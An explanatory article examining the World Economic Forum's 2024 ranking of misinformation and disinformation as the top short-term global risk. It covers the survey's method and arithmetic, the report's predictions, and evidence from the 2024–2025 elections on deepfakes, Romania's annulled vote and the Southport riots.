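# The World Economic Forum's 2024 ranking of misinformation and disinformation as the top short-term global risk

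## What did the 2024 survey measure, and what did it find?

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2024* ranked misinformation and disinformation first among 34 global risks by their likely severity over the next two years. The Forum, based just outside Geneva, brings together people from business, politics, universities and civil society, most visibly at its annual meeting in Davos. It publishes a Global Risks Report each January, shortly before that meeting, and released the nineteenth edition on 10 January 2024. Two long-standing partners, the insurance broker and consultancy Marsh McLennan and the insurer Zurich Insurance Group, helped shape that edition's themes.

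Misinformation is false or misleading information, whether or not anyone means to deceive, and disinformation is the kind that someone spreads in order to deceive. The World Economic Forum treated the pair as a single risk and often called it "false information". In its glossary, the Forum defines a "global risk" as the possibility of an event or condition that would harm a significant share of the world's GDP, population or natural resources.

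The survey's definition of misinformation and disinformation is narrower than everyday usage. It covers persistent false information, deliberate or not, that spreads widely through media networks and significantly shifts public opinion "towards distrust in facts and authority". A single hoax would not qualify, nor would a flood of fabricated stories that nobody believed. The definition therefore includes some of the harm, which matters when interpreting the scores respondents gave this risk.

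### How the survey worked

The ranking comes from the Global Risks Perception Survey (GRPS), a questionnaire that the Forum gives to people in its own networks. The survey records their opinions, not the amount of false information in circulation or its effects on people. A second Forum survey, the Executive Opinion Survey, asks business leaders about threats to their own countries, and the Forum does not use it for the global ranking.

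The World Economic Forum collected responses between 4 September and 9 October 2023. The survey closed two days after Hamas attacked Israel, and the Forum treats the results as predating the war in Gaza. It reports receiving 1,852 responses and keeping 1,490. It kept a response only if the respondent spent at least two minutes on the form and answered at least one question that wasn't about their own background. The Forum used browser cookies to detect repeat submissions, and it removed partial responses whose IP address and personal details matched those of a completed one.

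Of the 1,490 remaining respondents, 1,312 rated the severity of at least one risk. The first-place ranking of misinformation and disinformation is therefore based on answers from at most 1,312 people, although the Forum reports 1,490 in its summary.

Of the respondents, 715 (48%) worked in the private sector, 276 (19%) in academia, 183 (12%) in government, 152 (10%) in civil society and 127 (9%) in international organizations. More than half were between 40 and 59 years old. The Forum gave every respondent equal weight, so the private sector counted for almost four times as much as government. This made little difference at the top of the list, because all five groups had misinformation and extreme weather as their top two risks. Misinformation ranked first in three groups and extreme weather in two.

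The questionnaire did not match respondents to their areas of expertise. Many of them surely are the "experts" and "global leaders" the Forum calls them, but the same person could rate inflation, infectious disease, armed conflict and false information. A banker's view of disinformation counted as much as that of someone who studies it.

For the severity ranking, respondents rated the likely impact of each of 34 risks from 1 (low) to 7 (high), first over two years and then over ten. The Forum asked them to consider the effect on populations, the economy or environmental resources worldwide. It then averaged the ratings for each risk to get a severity score and ranked the risks by that score.

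This part of the survey did not ask separately about probability. It asked about "likely impact", so respondents could rate the damage a risk would do if it happened, or lower the rating if the risk seemed remote. Many probably did the second. In the two-year ranking of 34 risks, labour shortages came 22nd, above biological, chemical or nuclear hazards (31st) and terrorist attacks (32nd). Few people can believe that a shortage of workers would do more damage than a nuclear accident or an engineered disease, but they may well believe that it is more likely to happen by 2026. If respondents did take probability into account, a high score for false information could reflect confidence that it was coming, or had already come, as much as a judgment about how bad it would be.

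### Two questions about false information

False information appeared in two parts of the survey under two different names, and it is easy to run the results together.

For the year ahead, the survey listed 20 possible events and asked respondents to pick up to five that were most likely to present "a material crisis on a global scale in 2024". The Forum ranked the events by the share of respondents who picked them. Extreme weather came first with 66%, followed by "AI-generated misinformation and disinformation" with 53%. Because respondents could pick up to five events, these figures do not show how many thought each was the most likely crisis. The Forum's own summary mistakenly describes two-thirds of respondents as ranking extreme weather the "top risk".

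In the other part, respondents rated the severity of 34 risks. The item "Misinformation and disinformation", which did not mention AI, ranked first over two years and fifth over ten.

| Risk | Likely crisis in 2024 (share picking it) | Severity rank, two years | Severity rank, ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation and disinformation | 53% ("AI-generated" only) | 1st | 5th |
| Extreme weather | 66% | 2nd | 1st |
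| Societal polarization | 46% | 3rd | 9th |
| Cyber insecurity | 39% ("Cyberattacks") | 4th | 8th |
| Interstate armed conflict | 25% | 5th | 15th |
| Adverse outcomes of AI technologies | not among the 20 options | 29th | 6th |

The last row gives reason to doubt that the 2024 survey expressed alarm about AI. Respondents ranked the harmful effects of AI technologies 29th over two years, just ahead of unemployment, but sixth over ten years, because they expected serious harm from AI in general to take longer. So although they ranked false information as the top short-term risk, on average they did not see AI itself as a severe short-term danger. They may have thought of false information as the one early harm from AI, or they may equally have had in mind politicians, television channels and social media accounts that needed no AI.

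The 53% who chose AI-generated false information in the one-year question include both people who feared AI and people who feared false information and took the closest option, and the question cannot separate them. Its list of 20 risks offered false information only in the AI-generated form, so a respondent who worried about the ordinary kind had to choose that option, write something into a free-text box or leave the worry out.

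### What a score of 4.7 amounts to

The Forum published the full spread of two-year answers for a few of the risks, including misinformation and interstate armed conflict.

| Rating | Misinformation and disinformation | Interstate armed conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 7 (high severity) | 16% | 8% |
| 6 | 15% | 13% |
| 5 | 23% | 20% |
| 4 | 21% | 24% |
| 3 | 16% | 19% |
| 2 | 7% | 12% |
| 1 (low severity) | 1% | 3% |
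| Average | 4.7 | 4.2 |

The average is the sum of each rating multiplied by its share, divided by the total of the shares. For misinformation, the sum is 7×16 + 6×15 + 5×23 + 4×21 + 3×16 + 2×7 + 1×1, or 464. The shares add up to 99 because of rounding, so the average is 464 divided by 99, or 4.69. The same calculation for armed conflict gives 414 divided by 99, or 4.18.

Misinformation and disinformation ranked as the most severe short-term risk with a score about 0.7 points above the scale's midpoint of 4. About 54% of respondents rated it 5 or higher, and 24% rated it 3 or lower. Only 16% gave it the maximum, though that was twice the share for armed conflict. The ranking alone doesn't show that concern was fairly widespread or that respondents disagreed considerably about how severe the risk was.

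Ranks also exaggerate small differences in score. Armed conflict ranked fifth with a score of 4.2, and economic downturn ranked ninth with 4.1, so a difference of roughly a tenth of a point put them four places apart.

Extreme weather ranked second. The Forum's chapter on short-term risks does not give its score, but its rank places it between 4.2 and 4.7, so misinformation led by at most about half a point. Two of the five groups of respondents ranked extreme weather first, which suggests that the lead was not large.

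If the 1,312 respondents were a random sample from a larger population, the 95% margin of error for the average misinformation score would be about 0.08 of a point in either direction, given the answers' standard deviation of about 1.5. A half-point gap, like the one between misinformation and armed conflict, is far too large to be due to chance, but chance could explain a gap of a few hundredths between misinformation and extreme weather.

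That margin of error describes only how much the average would move if the Forum kept drawing new random samples from the same pool. But the Forum sent the survey to its own communities, and members chose whether to answer. Its account of the method doesn't include the number of people invited, so the response rate is unknown. If members of these networks follow politics and the news more closely than most people do, or if the most worried members were also the most willing to fill in a long form, their answers are biased. A larger sample from the same source would shrink the margin of error but not the bias. The score is good evidence of what Forum respondents thought in September 2023, but much weaker evidence of what the world's experts thought, let alone the public.

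### From sixteenth place to first

A year earlier, misinformation and disinformation had ranked 16th on the two-year list. The 15-place rise may partly reflect a sudden change in respondents' views. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, between the two surveys, and the Forum cited easy-to-use AI tools and a crowded election calendar as reasons for the rise. But the questionnaire had also changed.

The Forum added seven risks to the list, including censorship and surveillance, the erosion of human rights and intrastate violence. It removed those that described a failure of governance, including failure to mitigate or adapt to climate change, because it held that the list should name risks rather than failures to act on them. It also separated extreme weather from other natural disasters, and AI from other frontier technologies. The cost-of-living crisis, which topped the 2023 ranking, no longer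 appears under that name among the 34 risks, although it stayed on the one-year list. Removing a risk can lift those below it by one place. This may explain a few of the 15 places that misinformation rose, but hardly all of them, and the added risks could have pushed it down.

The Forum also moved misinformation and disinformation from the "societal" category to the "technological" one. The new label does not by itself change anyone's rating, but colouring false information as a technological risk on a chart can lead readers to connect it with AI.

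The Forum revised the names and definitions of the risks it carried over, and merged or expanded some of them. It maintained that the basic concept of each had stayed broadly the same, so that results could still be compared over time. Some meanings may still have shifted slightly, so a difference of a few tenths of a point between two years could reflect the new wording rather than a change in the world.

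Severity scores fell for almost all risks, which complicates the story of a sudden climb. The average for the top ten dropped from 5.2 to 4.3 in a year, and the score of the top risk dropped from 5.5, for the cost-of-living crisis, to 4.7, for false information. A score of 4.7 would have been well below the top-ten average in the previous year's survey. False information could therefore have risen in rank with a higher score than in 2023, the same score or even a slightly lower one, provided that other risks fell further. The ranking shows that respondents came to see it as worse relative to other risks, but not whether they came to see it as worse in absolute terms.

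### Later rankings

Misinformation and disinformation again ranked first among risks over the next two years in the Forum's January 2025 report. They fell to second in the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026), which was published on 14 January 2026 and drew on more than 1,300 respondents. Geoeconomic confrontation, in which states use tariffs, sanctions and similar economic weapons against each other, ranked first. Extreme weather fell from second to fourth over the same horizon, according to the trade publication MHL News' *Global Risks in 2026*. The adverse outcomes of AI ranked 30th over two years and fifth over ten, almost exactly as in 2024, so two years of rapid progress in AI had barely changed respondents' view that its general harms were further off.

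The World Economic Forum found that 7% of respondents named misinformation and disinformation as the top risk for 2026, which put it fifth. Geoeconomic confrontation came first with 18%. The drop from 53% in the 2024 survey means very little, because respondents to that survey could pick five risks each.

A better check from outside the Forum is the 2024 risk survey that the United Nations (2024) ran for its first Global Risk Report. More than 1,100 respondents from governments, business, civil society and academia in 136 countries assessed 28 risks, and the UN combined their views of how likely and how severe each risk was into a single importance score. Mis- and disinformation came third with 35.4, behind climate change inaction (37.2) and large-scale pollution (36.0). The lowest score was 23.4.

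The two surveys used different questions and respondents, but false information ranked near the top in both, so it is harder to dismiss the Forum's result as a product of whom it chose to survey. The UN survey's leading risk, inaction on climate change, is close to the items that the Forum had just removed from its list.

The UN also asked about timing. About 84% of those who gave an answer said that false information was already doing significant harm to a substantial part of humanity, the highest figure for any risk. Rising inequality came next with 77%. This fits the suspicion that respondents to such surveys rate false information highly partly because they are so sure that it is happening. Respondents also placed it among the five risks that international institutions were least ready to handle. Mis- and disinformation ranked higher in Europe, North America, Latin America and sub-Saharan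 Africa than elsewhere, and did not make the top ten in North Africa and Western Asia.

The second edition of the UN's risk survey, in September 2026, covered 1,300 people in 155 countries. Its published key findings deal with war, AI, climate and pandemics but don't mention false information. Climate change inaction still ranked first in importance. *World Fears Major War More Than Any Other Global Risk* (2026), a UN News story carried by allAfrica, places misinformation with environmental threats and pandemics among the worries that dominated two years earlier, and describes geopolitical tension, war and a weakening rule of law as now central. Large-scale war had climbed 16 places, a rise that Xinhua's *Fear for major war grows sharply as imminent global risk* (2026) attributes to the ranking by imminence. That must be right, because war was already tenth for importance in 2024 and could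 not have risen that far in the importance ranking.

*Riesgos globales ONU 2026* (2026), from the Spanish news site EcoAvant, reported that respondents rated every risk in the UN's political category as more important than in 2024, when the category included mis- and disinformation. If the UN kept that classification, respondents saw false information as a bigger problem in 2026 than in 2024, even as war drew attention away from it.

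## What harm did the report expect from false information?

The World Economic Forum described the danger in a four-page chapter called "False information", which starts with technology and then discusses elections, polarization and state control. The ranking did not include respondents' reasons. Those who gave a risk the top score also answered a follow-up question about what worried them, but the chapter includes none of their answers.

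These reasons therefore come mostly from the report's writers. The Forum consulted more than 160 experts in workshops and interviews, but it doesn't identify which claims came from them. The chapter's 22 endnotes point mainly to news stories and to reports from governments, think tanks and campaign groups. None cites a journal article, and none of their titles suggests a study of how much false information changes beliefs or votes.

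### Technology

The World Economic Forum's argument begins with the claim that faking things no longer takes skill. It says easy-to-use AI tools had already caused an "explosion" in falsified information and synthetic content, from cloned voices to counterfeit websites. Synthetic content is text, images, audio or video that someone has generated or altered with AI or other digital tools. Anyone who had tried ChatGPT could see that the tools were easy to use, but the Forum gives no figures or source for the explosion.

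The Forum also expected campaigns to become more personal, to target groups such as minority communities, and to move onto private channels such as WhatsApp and WeChat. Its evidence is three news stories, about disinformation aimed at voters of colour in the United States in 2020, a Hindu nationalist campaign in India, and American warnings about China. The 2020 campaign took place two years before ChatGPT came out, so it supports the prediction about targeting but no claim about AI. The Forum cites a report from NATO's centre for strategic communications for its prediction that overlapping campaigns would overwhelm social media companies, and concedes in the same note that AI could also help moderators.

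The Forum said AI-made content was becoming harder to tell from human-made content, even for digitally literate people and specialized software. It cited a project at MIT and a 2022 report by Europol, the EU's police agency. It added that detection research was "radically underfunded" compared with the technology itself, citing a Politico article titled "The race to detect AI can be won".

Labels would not solve the problem either. Some are digital marks that viewers never see, and others are warnings that do not stop the content from spreading. The Forum suggests that an AI-generated campaign video could sway voters and fuel protests even if it carried a warning. The Forum's note cites a news story about American regulators puzzling over deepfake adverts, which show real people saying or doing things they never said or did. The story is evidence that regulators were concerned, but not that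 labelled videos sway voters.

The Forum asserts that recent advances had increased the "volume, reach and efficacy" of falsified information, and the claim about efficacy is the weakest part of its argument. Volume and reach can grow a great deal without efficacy growing, if people ignore what they see or already agree with it. Most of the political harm described in the rest of the chapter depends on false information becoming more effective, or at least on more of it having more effect, and the Forum offers no source for either.

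*These are the biggest global risks we face in 2024 and beyond* (Heading, 2024) attributes the growing concern "in large part" to AI's potential to flood information systems with false narratives. Sophie Heading was one of the three people on the report's core team, so the article is a good guide to what the team thought, though not necessarily to what respondents had in mind.

The Forum also predicted new classes of crime, including non-consensual deepfake pornography and stock market manipulation, again citing the Europol report. These crimes can seriously harm their victims without shifting public opinion, so they fit poorly with the survey's definition of misinformation and disinformation.

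### Elections

The World Economic Forum expected close to three billion people to vote over the following two years. It feared that false information could damage the "real and perceived legitimacy" of the governments they elected. The report does not explain the difference, but presumably a government lacks real legitimacy if lies decided the vote, and perceived legitimacy if many citizens believe the vote was unfair, whether or not it was. Perceived legitimacy can collapse even if no votes change, so evidence that false information failed to swing an election would address only the concern about real legitimacy.

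The Global Risks Report 2024 warns that doubts about an election could lead to unrest, violence and terrorism, then to internal conflict and, "in more extreme cases", to state collapse. If the country's economy were important enough, global trade and financial markets could suffer too. State-backed campaigns could also damage relations between countries and lead to sanctions, cyber operations and the detention of people because of their nationality, ethnicity or religion. The report cites a source only for the claims about state-backed campaigns, a European Parliament paper on foreign interference. It names no country where a doubted election had led to state collapse in this way and gives no estimate of how likely that was.

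Business leaders shared this concern to very different degrees. A map in the chapter shows upcoming elections alongside national results from the Executive Opinion Survey.

| Place | People the Forum counted | Rank of false information among 36 national risks |
|---|---|---|
| India | over 1.4 billion | 1st |
| United States | nearly 340 million | 6th |
| European Union | nearly 450 million | 8th |
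| United Kingdom | nearly 68 million | 11th |
| Mexico | 128 million | 11th |
| Indonesia | nearly 278 million | 18th |
| South Africa | over 60 million | 22nd |
| Russia | around 145 million | no rank given |

The middle column adds up to about 2.87 billion, and the Forum's note cites tables of national populations, so "close to three billion" seems to count everyone who lived in these places, including children, and not just voters. Heading gives "more than 3 billion". Zahidi (2024), a managing director of the Forum, gives "nearly 4 billion" in *How to navigate an era of disruption, disinformation, and division*, but includes municipal polls. International IDEA, an intergovernmental organization that supports democracy and elections, later counted 1.6 billion people who cast ballots in national elections in 2024, which was still a record. That count leaves out 2025, but the Forum's map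 showed all its elections as due in 2024 or, at the latest, January 2025.

The ranks come from a survey of more than 11,000 business leaders in 113 economies, conducted between April and August 2023. Each chose five risks from a list of 36. According to the World Economic Forum's *Appendix C* (2024), the Forum took a simple average of the national ranks for each group of countries, so Malta counted as much as Germany towards the EU's result.

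Business leaders ranked false information among the top five risks in only seven of the 113 economies. It came first in India, fourth in El Salvador, and fifth in Czechia, Ireland, Pakistan, Romania and Saudi Arabia. Economic downturn was in the top five in 102 economies, and came first in the United States, the United Kingdom, Mexico and Indonesia. In South Africa, energy shortages came first.

Their occupation alone can't explain the contrast with the global ranking, because private-sector respondents to the global survey also placed false information in their top two. The difference probably comes more from the questions asked. People who rated risks to the whole world gave false information a high score, while people who had to choose five threats to their own country mostly chose economic ones. Both groups could be right, because a problem can be serious in many countries without being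 among the five worst in most of them. But if false information threatened particular elections as gravely as the chapter suggests, one might expect it to rank higher in the countries about to hold them, as it did in India.

The chapter qualifies most of its election claims with "could" or "may", but the Forum was less cautious in its publicity. The World Economic Forum's *These are the 3 biggest emerging risks the world is facing* says false information "will present one of the biggest ever challenges to the democratic process". The World Economic Forum's press release *Global Risks 2024* (2024) describes the link between falsified information and unrest as taking "centre stage" amid the elections. Carolina Klint of Marsh McLennan used wording closer to the chapter's. In Eco-Business' *WEF says world faces ‘gloomy outlook’ as AI, climate threats rise*, she calls the risk to the year's main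 elections "significant" and warns that content such as faked videos could put the legitimacy of elected governments in question.

### Polarization and the map of linked risks

The most strongly connected pair of risks was false information and societal polarization, which the survey defines as ideological and cultural divisions that weaken social stability. According to the World Economic Forum's *Appendix B* (2024), each respondent saw ten risks, chosen at random from the 34, and selected up to five others that each of the ten was likely to trigger. The Forum tallied the answers and drew them as a network of risks, leaving out links that fewer than 25% of respondents had identified.

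At least one risk was paired with a consequence by 1,049 people. If they had all worked through the ten risks they were shown, about 309 people would have considered each of the 34 risks (1,049 × 10 ÷ 34). The 25% threshold presumably applies to the people who saw a given risk, because a quarter of all 1,049 would be 262 people, and hardly any link could have reached that number. A line on the map would then have needed about 77 people to agree.

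The map records what respondents believed about causes. It does not measure whether societies became more polarized where more false information circulated. Respondents may have drawn on real knowledge or repeated a connection they had often read about. The survey's definition of false information also encourages the link to polarization, because it includes distrust, which resembles social division.

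Like the 2024 map, the Forum's earlier maps recorded only respondents' opinions about how risks were connected. *Evolution of Threats in the Global Risk Network*, a 2018 analysis of the Forum's risk networks, reports that the older survey asked experts to name three to six pairs of strongly connected risks. The 2024 survey improved on this by having respondents choose which risk would trigger which.

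The World Economic Forum expected false information and polarization to reinforce each other. It argued that people in polarized societies are more likely to trust information that confirms their beliefs, whether or not it is true, and that false information then divides them further, until they disagree about facts as well as politics. It cited no research for either effect. The Forum expected this division to affect debates on public health, education and the environment, and to increase hostility ranging from discrimination at work to hate crimes and terrorism. It also expected people to judge information by the leader who shared it, which could give politicians, influencers, business leaders and extremist groups more power over what their followers accept as true.

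The Forum argues that false information may do harm even without fake content. Where people already see governments and the media as sources of false information, raising the question of whether something is fabricated may be enough. A politician caught on a genuine recording, for instance, could call it a deepfake and escape the consequences. The advantage gained by dismissing true evidence as fake is known as the liar's dividend. The only source the Forum cites here is the 2023 Edelman Trust Barometer, an opinion survey that supports the claim about distrust but does not show that people can escape consequences by calling real evidence fake. If the Forum's claim is right, removing every deepfake from the internet would not remove the problem, because people could still exploit the suspicion that deepfakes exist.

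### Censorship and control

The Forum warned that some governments and platforms might do too little to curb false information because they wanted to protect free speech. Others might use false information as a reason to control what people can read and write. The Forum expected governments to have increasing power to decide what is true, which ruling parties could use against journalists and opponents.

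The Global Risks Report 2024 supports this warning better than the rest of the chapter. It cites Freedom House, Amnesty International and the Economist Intelligence Unit, among others, on declining press and internet freedom. It notes that people had already gone to prison in Belarus and Nicaragua, and died in Myanmar and Iran, over online speech, and that Twitter and YouTube agreed in January 2023 to remove links to a BBC documentary in India. These cases show that governments suppress speech, but not that the spread of false information makes them do it more. A government that wants to jail its critics can usually find another pretext.

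The World Economic Forum described a possible "vicious cycle" in which fear of misinformation leads to wider control of information, which then exposes citizens to repression and to their own government's disinformation. It thought the danger was greatest in countries with upcoming elections, where leaders could use a crackdown on real or imagined foreign interference to increase their control. It considered flawed democracies most at risk, but thought mature ones were also vulnerable.

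Survey respondents were less worried about censorship and surveillance, which they ranked 21st over two years, and the erosion of human rights, which they ranked 15th, than about false information. They linked both strongly to false information on the report's map of connections between risks. The Forum infers that respondents thought the three risks were likely to occur together, but respondents had judged what each risk would trigger if it arose, not how likely it was to arise.

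### Proposed responses

Respondents who gave a risk a ten-year severity score of 6 or 7 could choose up to three of nine approaches that they thought had "the most potential" to reduce it. For false information, 86% chose public awareness and education, the highest share that any approach received for any risk in the published results, and 54% chose cooperation among governments, companies and other groups. These figures cover only people who already considered the problem severe, and they don't show which approaches had worked.

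In *Responding to global risks* (2024), the World Economic Forum argues that single countries can do little to control the spread of AI-generated content, but can teach pupils what AI can do and how to identify trustworthy sources. It also urges private developers to release frontier models, the most advanced AI systems, with restraint, although it makes this point about security in general. The Forum cites no evidence that such education reduces the harm from false information.

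Zahidi's longer list adds standards for responsible media, watermarks for AI-generated content, new laws on synthetic content and "ethical leadership". The chapter gives reasons to be wary of the watermarks and the laws. It casts doubt on whether labels would stop synthetic content from influencing people, and it warns that governments could abuse new powers over information. Both measures might still be worth having, but the Forum doesn't explain how to get their benefits without these dangers.

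### Predictions to compare with events

Much of the chapter concerns what could happen, which no outcome can refute. Some of its expectations for the two years to January 2026 are definite enough to check, at least roughly:

- Synthetic content would spread widely during election campaigns, and social media companies would struggle to contain it.
- False information would undermine the legitimacy of some newly elected governments and lead to unrest or violence.
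- False information and polarization would feed each other, and people would gain by casting doubt on genuine material.
- More governments would restrict speech in the name of fighting false information.
- Deepfake pornography and market manipulation with synthetic content would become more common.

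## What happened in the elections of 2024 and 2025?

People used AI in most of the countries that held competitive national elections in 2024, but researchers could not show that it had changed any result. The two events that came closest to the World Economic Forum's darker predictions, the annulment of Romania's presidential election and a week of riots in Britain, depended mainly on methods older than generative AI.

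### Counts of AI in elections

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, reviewed all 78 uses of AI in 2024 elections that the magazine WIRED had collected from around the world. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute that December, they reported no intent to deceive in 39 of them. In about half of those 39, campaigns were improving their own materials. One Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis used a clone of it to talk to voters. Four of the other 39 were financial scams, which leaves 35 attempts to deceive people about politics.

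For each deceptive case, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated the cost of making something similar without AI, for instance by hiring an actor or a photo editor. It was never more than a few hundred dollars. Making ten thousand fakes at that cost would be expensive, so the estimate answers fears of a single devastating deepfake better than fears of fakes in large numbers. On numbers, they cite the News Literacy Project, which found that "cheap fakes", misleading media made without AI, were seven times as common as AI-generated content in the misinformation it documented about the American election. In Bangladesh the ratio was more than 20 to one. These results matched the two men's prediction, made before the elections, that AI would not cause a wave of misinformation.

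Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, had far more data but published far less of it. According to Axios' *Elections dodge deepfake threat* (2024), AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of all the misinformation that Meta's fact-checking partners identified during the year's major elections. That total seems to include other misinformation, such as health hoaxes, so AI's share of political misinformation alone could be higher. Fact-checkers also choose what to check, and they can count only the AI content they recognize. In *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation*, the civil society alliance CIVICUS complains that Meta gave little detail and that the other platforms published no full account.

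The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, found 16 confirmed viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in the British general election of July 2024, as the engineering institution IET (2024) reported, and 11 in the French and European Parliament elections combined. The institute later found "far higher" but still moderate volumes in the American presidential campaign, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin.

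In *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute (RGE 11)*, Stockwell gave a parliamentary committee two reasons in January 2025 why misleading AI content had no visible effect on election results. There was little of it compared with other falsehoods, such as those spread by politicians and influencers, and the people who consumed deepfakes tended to agree with them already. On this account, deepfakes reinforced partisan divisions without winning over undecided voters, which supports the Forum's prediction about polarisation but counts against its prediction about elections.

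The broadest count came from the International Panel on the Information Environment, a scientific body based in Switzerland. *The Role of Generative AI Use in 2024 Elections Worldwide* (2025) covers 215 incidents in the 50 countries that held competitive national elections in 2024. Candidates and parties produced 25% of them and foreign actors 20%, while 46% had no known source. The panel found that 69% were described as harmful. This figure may overstate the harm, because the panel built its database from media reports, and journalists are more likely to write about a sinister use of AI than a dull one.

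CIVICUS mistakenly calls all 215 incidents deepfake disinformation, even though it reports that, in the panel's data, 38% of the incidents involving national parties and candidates were beneficial.

How common AI seemed depended heavily on what researchers counted. The table adds an earlier Turing Institute count, reported by TechInformed, and one from *Spitting Images Topline Data and Findings* by the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank.

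| Count | What qualified | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Turing Institute, via TechInformed | AI interference in a national election, January 2023 to May 2024 | 19 of 112 elections (17%) |
| GMF | A significant deepfake campaign, from autumn 2023 | 39% of elections; 133 deepfakes in 30 countries |
| IPIE | Any reported use of generative AI, 2024 | 80% of countries; 215 incidents |

Other researchers have measured AI-generated content as a share of everything posted, so their results don't depend on journalists noticing it. In *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election*, Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues (2025) ran a detector on 187,778 posts with images from X, Bluesky and Reddit in the week of the vote. It flagged 5.9% as "deepfakes", their term for any AI-generated image. In tests, the detector caught 77.9% of synthetic images and wrongly flagged 0.8% of real ones. If it was equally accurate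 on these posts, the true share *p* satisfies 0.779*p* + 0.008(1 − *p*) = 0.059, which gives about 6.6%.

About half of the flagged images were harmless or had nothing to do with politics. Politically harmful ones received only 0.1% of all views on X. But realistic fabricated images, the most deceptive type, did better than most other kinds of political images.

Campaigns themselves used AI about as often. Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026), in *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, collected websites, emails and X posts from 12,977 candidates for American office between 2023 and 2025. Their detectors flagged 7.6% of the texts and 6.1% of the images as AI-generated, and use rose over the period. These figures don't show whether the content was false, since a biography tidied up by a chatbot would count in the same way as a fabricated photograph.

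### What the counts miss

The Forum had expected false information to move onto private channels such as WhatsApp, where these studies have the least data. Researchers who work from news stories or public posts learn about a private message only if someone passes it on. The most convincing fakes are also the least likely to be counted, because a fake enters a database only after somebody has recognized it. The studies probably also undercount false information in countries with few journalists and in local elections, which fewer fact-checkers watch.

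Even a perfect count would not prove that a fake changed a result. A researcher would also need to know who saw it, how those people would have voted without it, and whether the difference was larger than the winning margin. In its press release, IPIE (2025) concedes that the effect of generative AI on particular elections remains hard to measure. The lack of proof therefore reflects the difficulty of measuring the effect as well as its weakness. Still, low reach puts some limit on how large the effect could plausibly be. If harmful synthetic images got one view in a thousand, as they did on X in Canada, each view would have to be extraordinarily persuasive to matter much.

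Comparable worldwide figures for 2025 do not exist, partly because the press lost interest. *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots* (Stockwell, 2025) describes more sophisticated disinformation that year, as well as attempts to reduce turnout and to feed chatbots false material. Days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a fake news bulletin showed Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. She won with 63% of the vote.

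### New Hampshire and India

The first famous case came eleven days after the Forum published its report. On 21 January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received phone calls in which a clone of Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. The Federal Communications Commission fined the political consultant responsible $6 million.

AI generated the voice, but the scheme was otherwise an ordinary robocall, and a human impersonator could have recorded the same message. Carr and Köhler (2024), in *AI-pocalypse Now?*, note that the deception was quickly uncovered. According to The Daily Beast's *Deepfakes Haven’t Destroyed Democracy—Yet*, state election officials testified that the call had no discernible effect on turnout, which was the highest in years. Some people may still have stayed home because of the call, but the high turnout rules out a large effect.

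India was a harder test, because its business leaders had ranked false information as the country's top risk. India and the United States had 30 incidents each, the most in the international panel's count. Kapoor and Narayanan found that Indians used deepfakes more for trolling than for spreading false information, and that one Indian fact-checker had reviewed about ten times as many cheap fakes and conventionally edited clips as deepfakes. In one video, someone had cut out the word "not" so that the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi appeared to predict victory for Narendra Modi.

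In Indonesia, Prabowo Subianto's campaign used AI to portray him, a former general accused of human rights abuses, as a likeable cartoon character. The cartoon may have influenced voters, but it made no false claim that a fact-checker could correct, so it would not count as misinformation under most definitions.

### Romania's annulled election

Romania came closest to fulfilling the Forum's prediction about legitimacy. Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent with single-digit support in most polls, won the first round of the presidential election on 24 November 2024 with about 23% of the vote. He had declared no campaign spending. On 4 December the president declassified intelligence files that described a coordinated TikTok campaign that used about 25,000 accounts and influencers who had taken undisclosed payments. Two days later the Constitutional Court annulled the election.

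The court's ruling mentioned undisclosed use of AI, but the files dealt mainly with networks of accounts, paid influencers and TikTok's treatment of Georgescu's videos. Much of what viewers saw was Georgescu himself saying things he believed. The deception was about who was paying for the videos and how popular they were. This is a serious problem for an election, but it is different from people believing false stories, and better detection of deepfakes would have done little about it. The files did not establish how many votes the campaign had won him.

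The annulment itself damaged trust. Georgescu's supporters believed that the court had cancelled a result it disliked, and the American vice-president, JD Vance, called the evidence flimsy. When the authorities barred Georgescu from the rerun in March 2025, some protesters clashed with police. The Forum had warned that such doubts could lead to internal conflict or even state collapse, but neither happened. Nicușor Dan, the centrist mayor of Bucharest, won the rerun in May with about 54% and took office.

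People outside Romania also doubted elections, but such doubts do not always come from false information. CIVICUS notes that many observers regarded Venezuela's official 2024 results as fraudulent. Protesters there had good reason to object, and more accurate information would have made the government seem less legitimate to them.

### The riots after Southport

On 29 July 2024 a 17-year-old killed three girls at a dance class in Southport, in north-west England. Within hours, social media accounts were falsely claiming that the attacker was a Muslim asylum seeker who had arrived by boat, and they gave him an invented name. He was born in Cardiff to Rwandan parents. The next evening a crowd attacked police outside a Southport mosque, and over the following week rioters in many towns and cities attacked mosques, shops and hotels that housed asylum seekers. Police made more than 1,000 arrests.

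This is the clearest case in the period of false information contributing to violence, and AI was hardly needed. The false claim that contributed to the riots was a few lines of text. People shared synthetic images and songs only once the riots were spreading.

The false claim was also only part of the cause, since hostility to immigration already existed and the rumour gave people an occasion to act on it. On 1 August, a judge allowed the press to name the attacker. Some of the worst violence came later, including an attempt to burn a hotel near Rotherham with asylum seekers inside. Rioters who still believed the rumour had ignored a prominent correction, and others presumably did not care whether it was true.

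The Forum had expected doubts about elections to cause unrest. Britain had voted on 4 July, more than three weeks before the attack, and the riots were not about the result. The Forum was right that false information could help start violence but, at least in this case, wrong about how. AI may play a larger part next time. *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation* (Horton, 2026) describes a Turing Institute report warning that people increasingly use AI to spread disinformation and incite violence after terrorist attacks and similar crises.

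### Doubt, censorship and deepfake crime

Some people did try to cast doubt on genuine material, as the Forum had predicted. In August 2024 Donald Trump falsely claimed that Kamala Harris's campaign had used AI to invent a crowd in a photograph of her arrival in Detroit. There is little sign that the claim helped him. Stockwell describes a genuine British parliamentary candidate whose edited profile picture led people to claim that he did not exist, and who received online abuse as a result.

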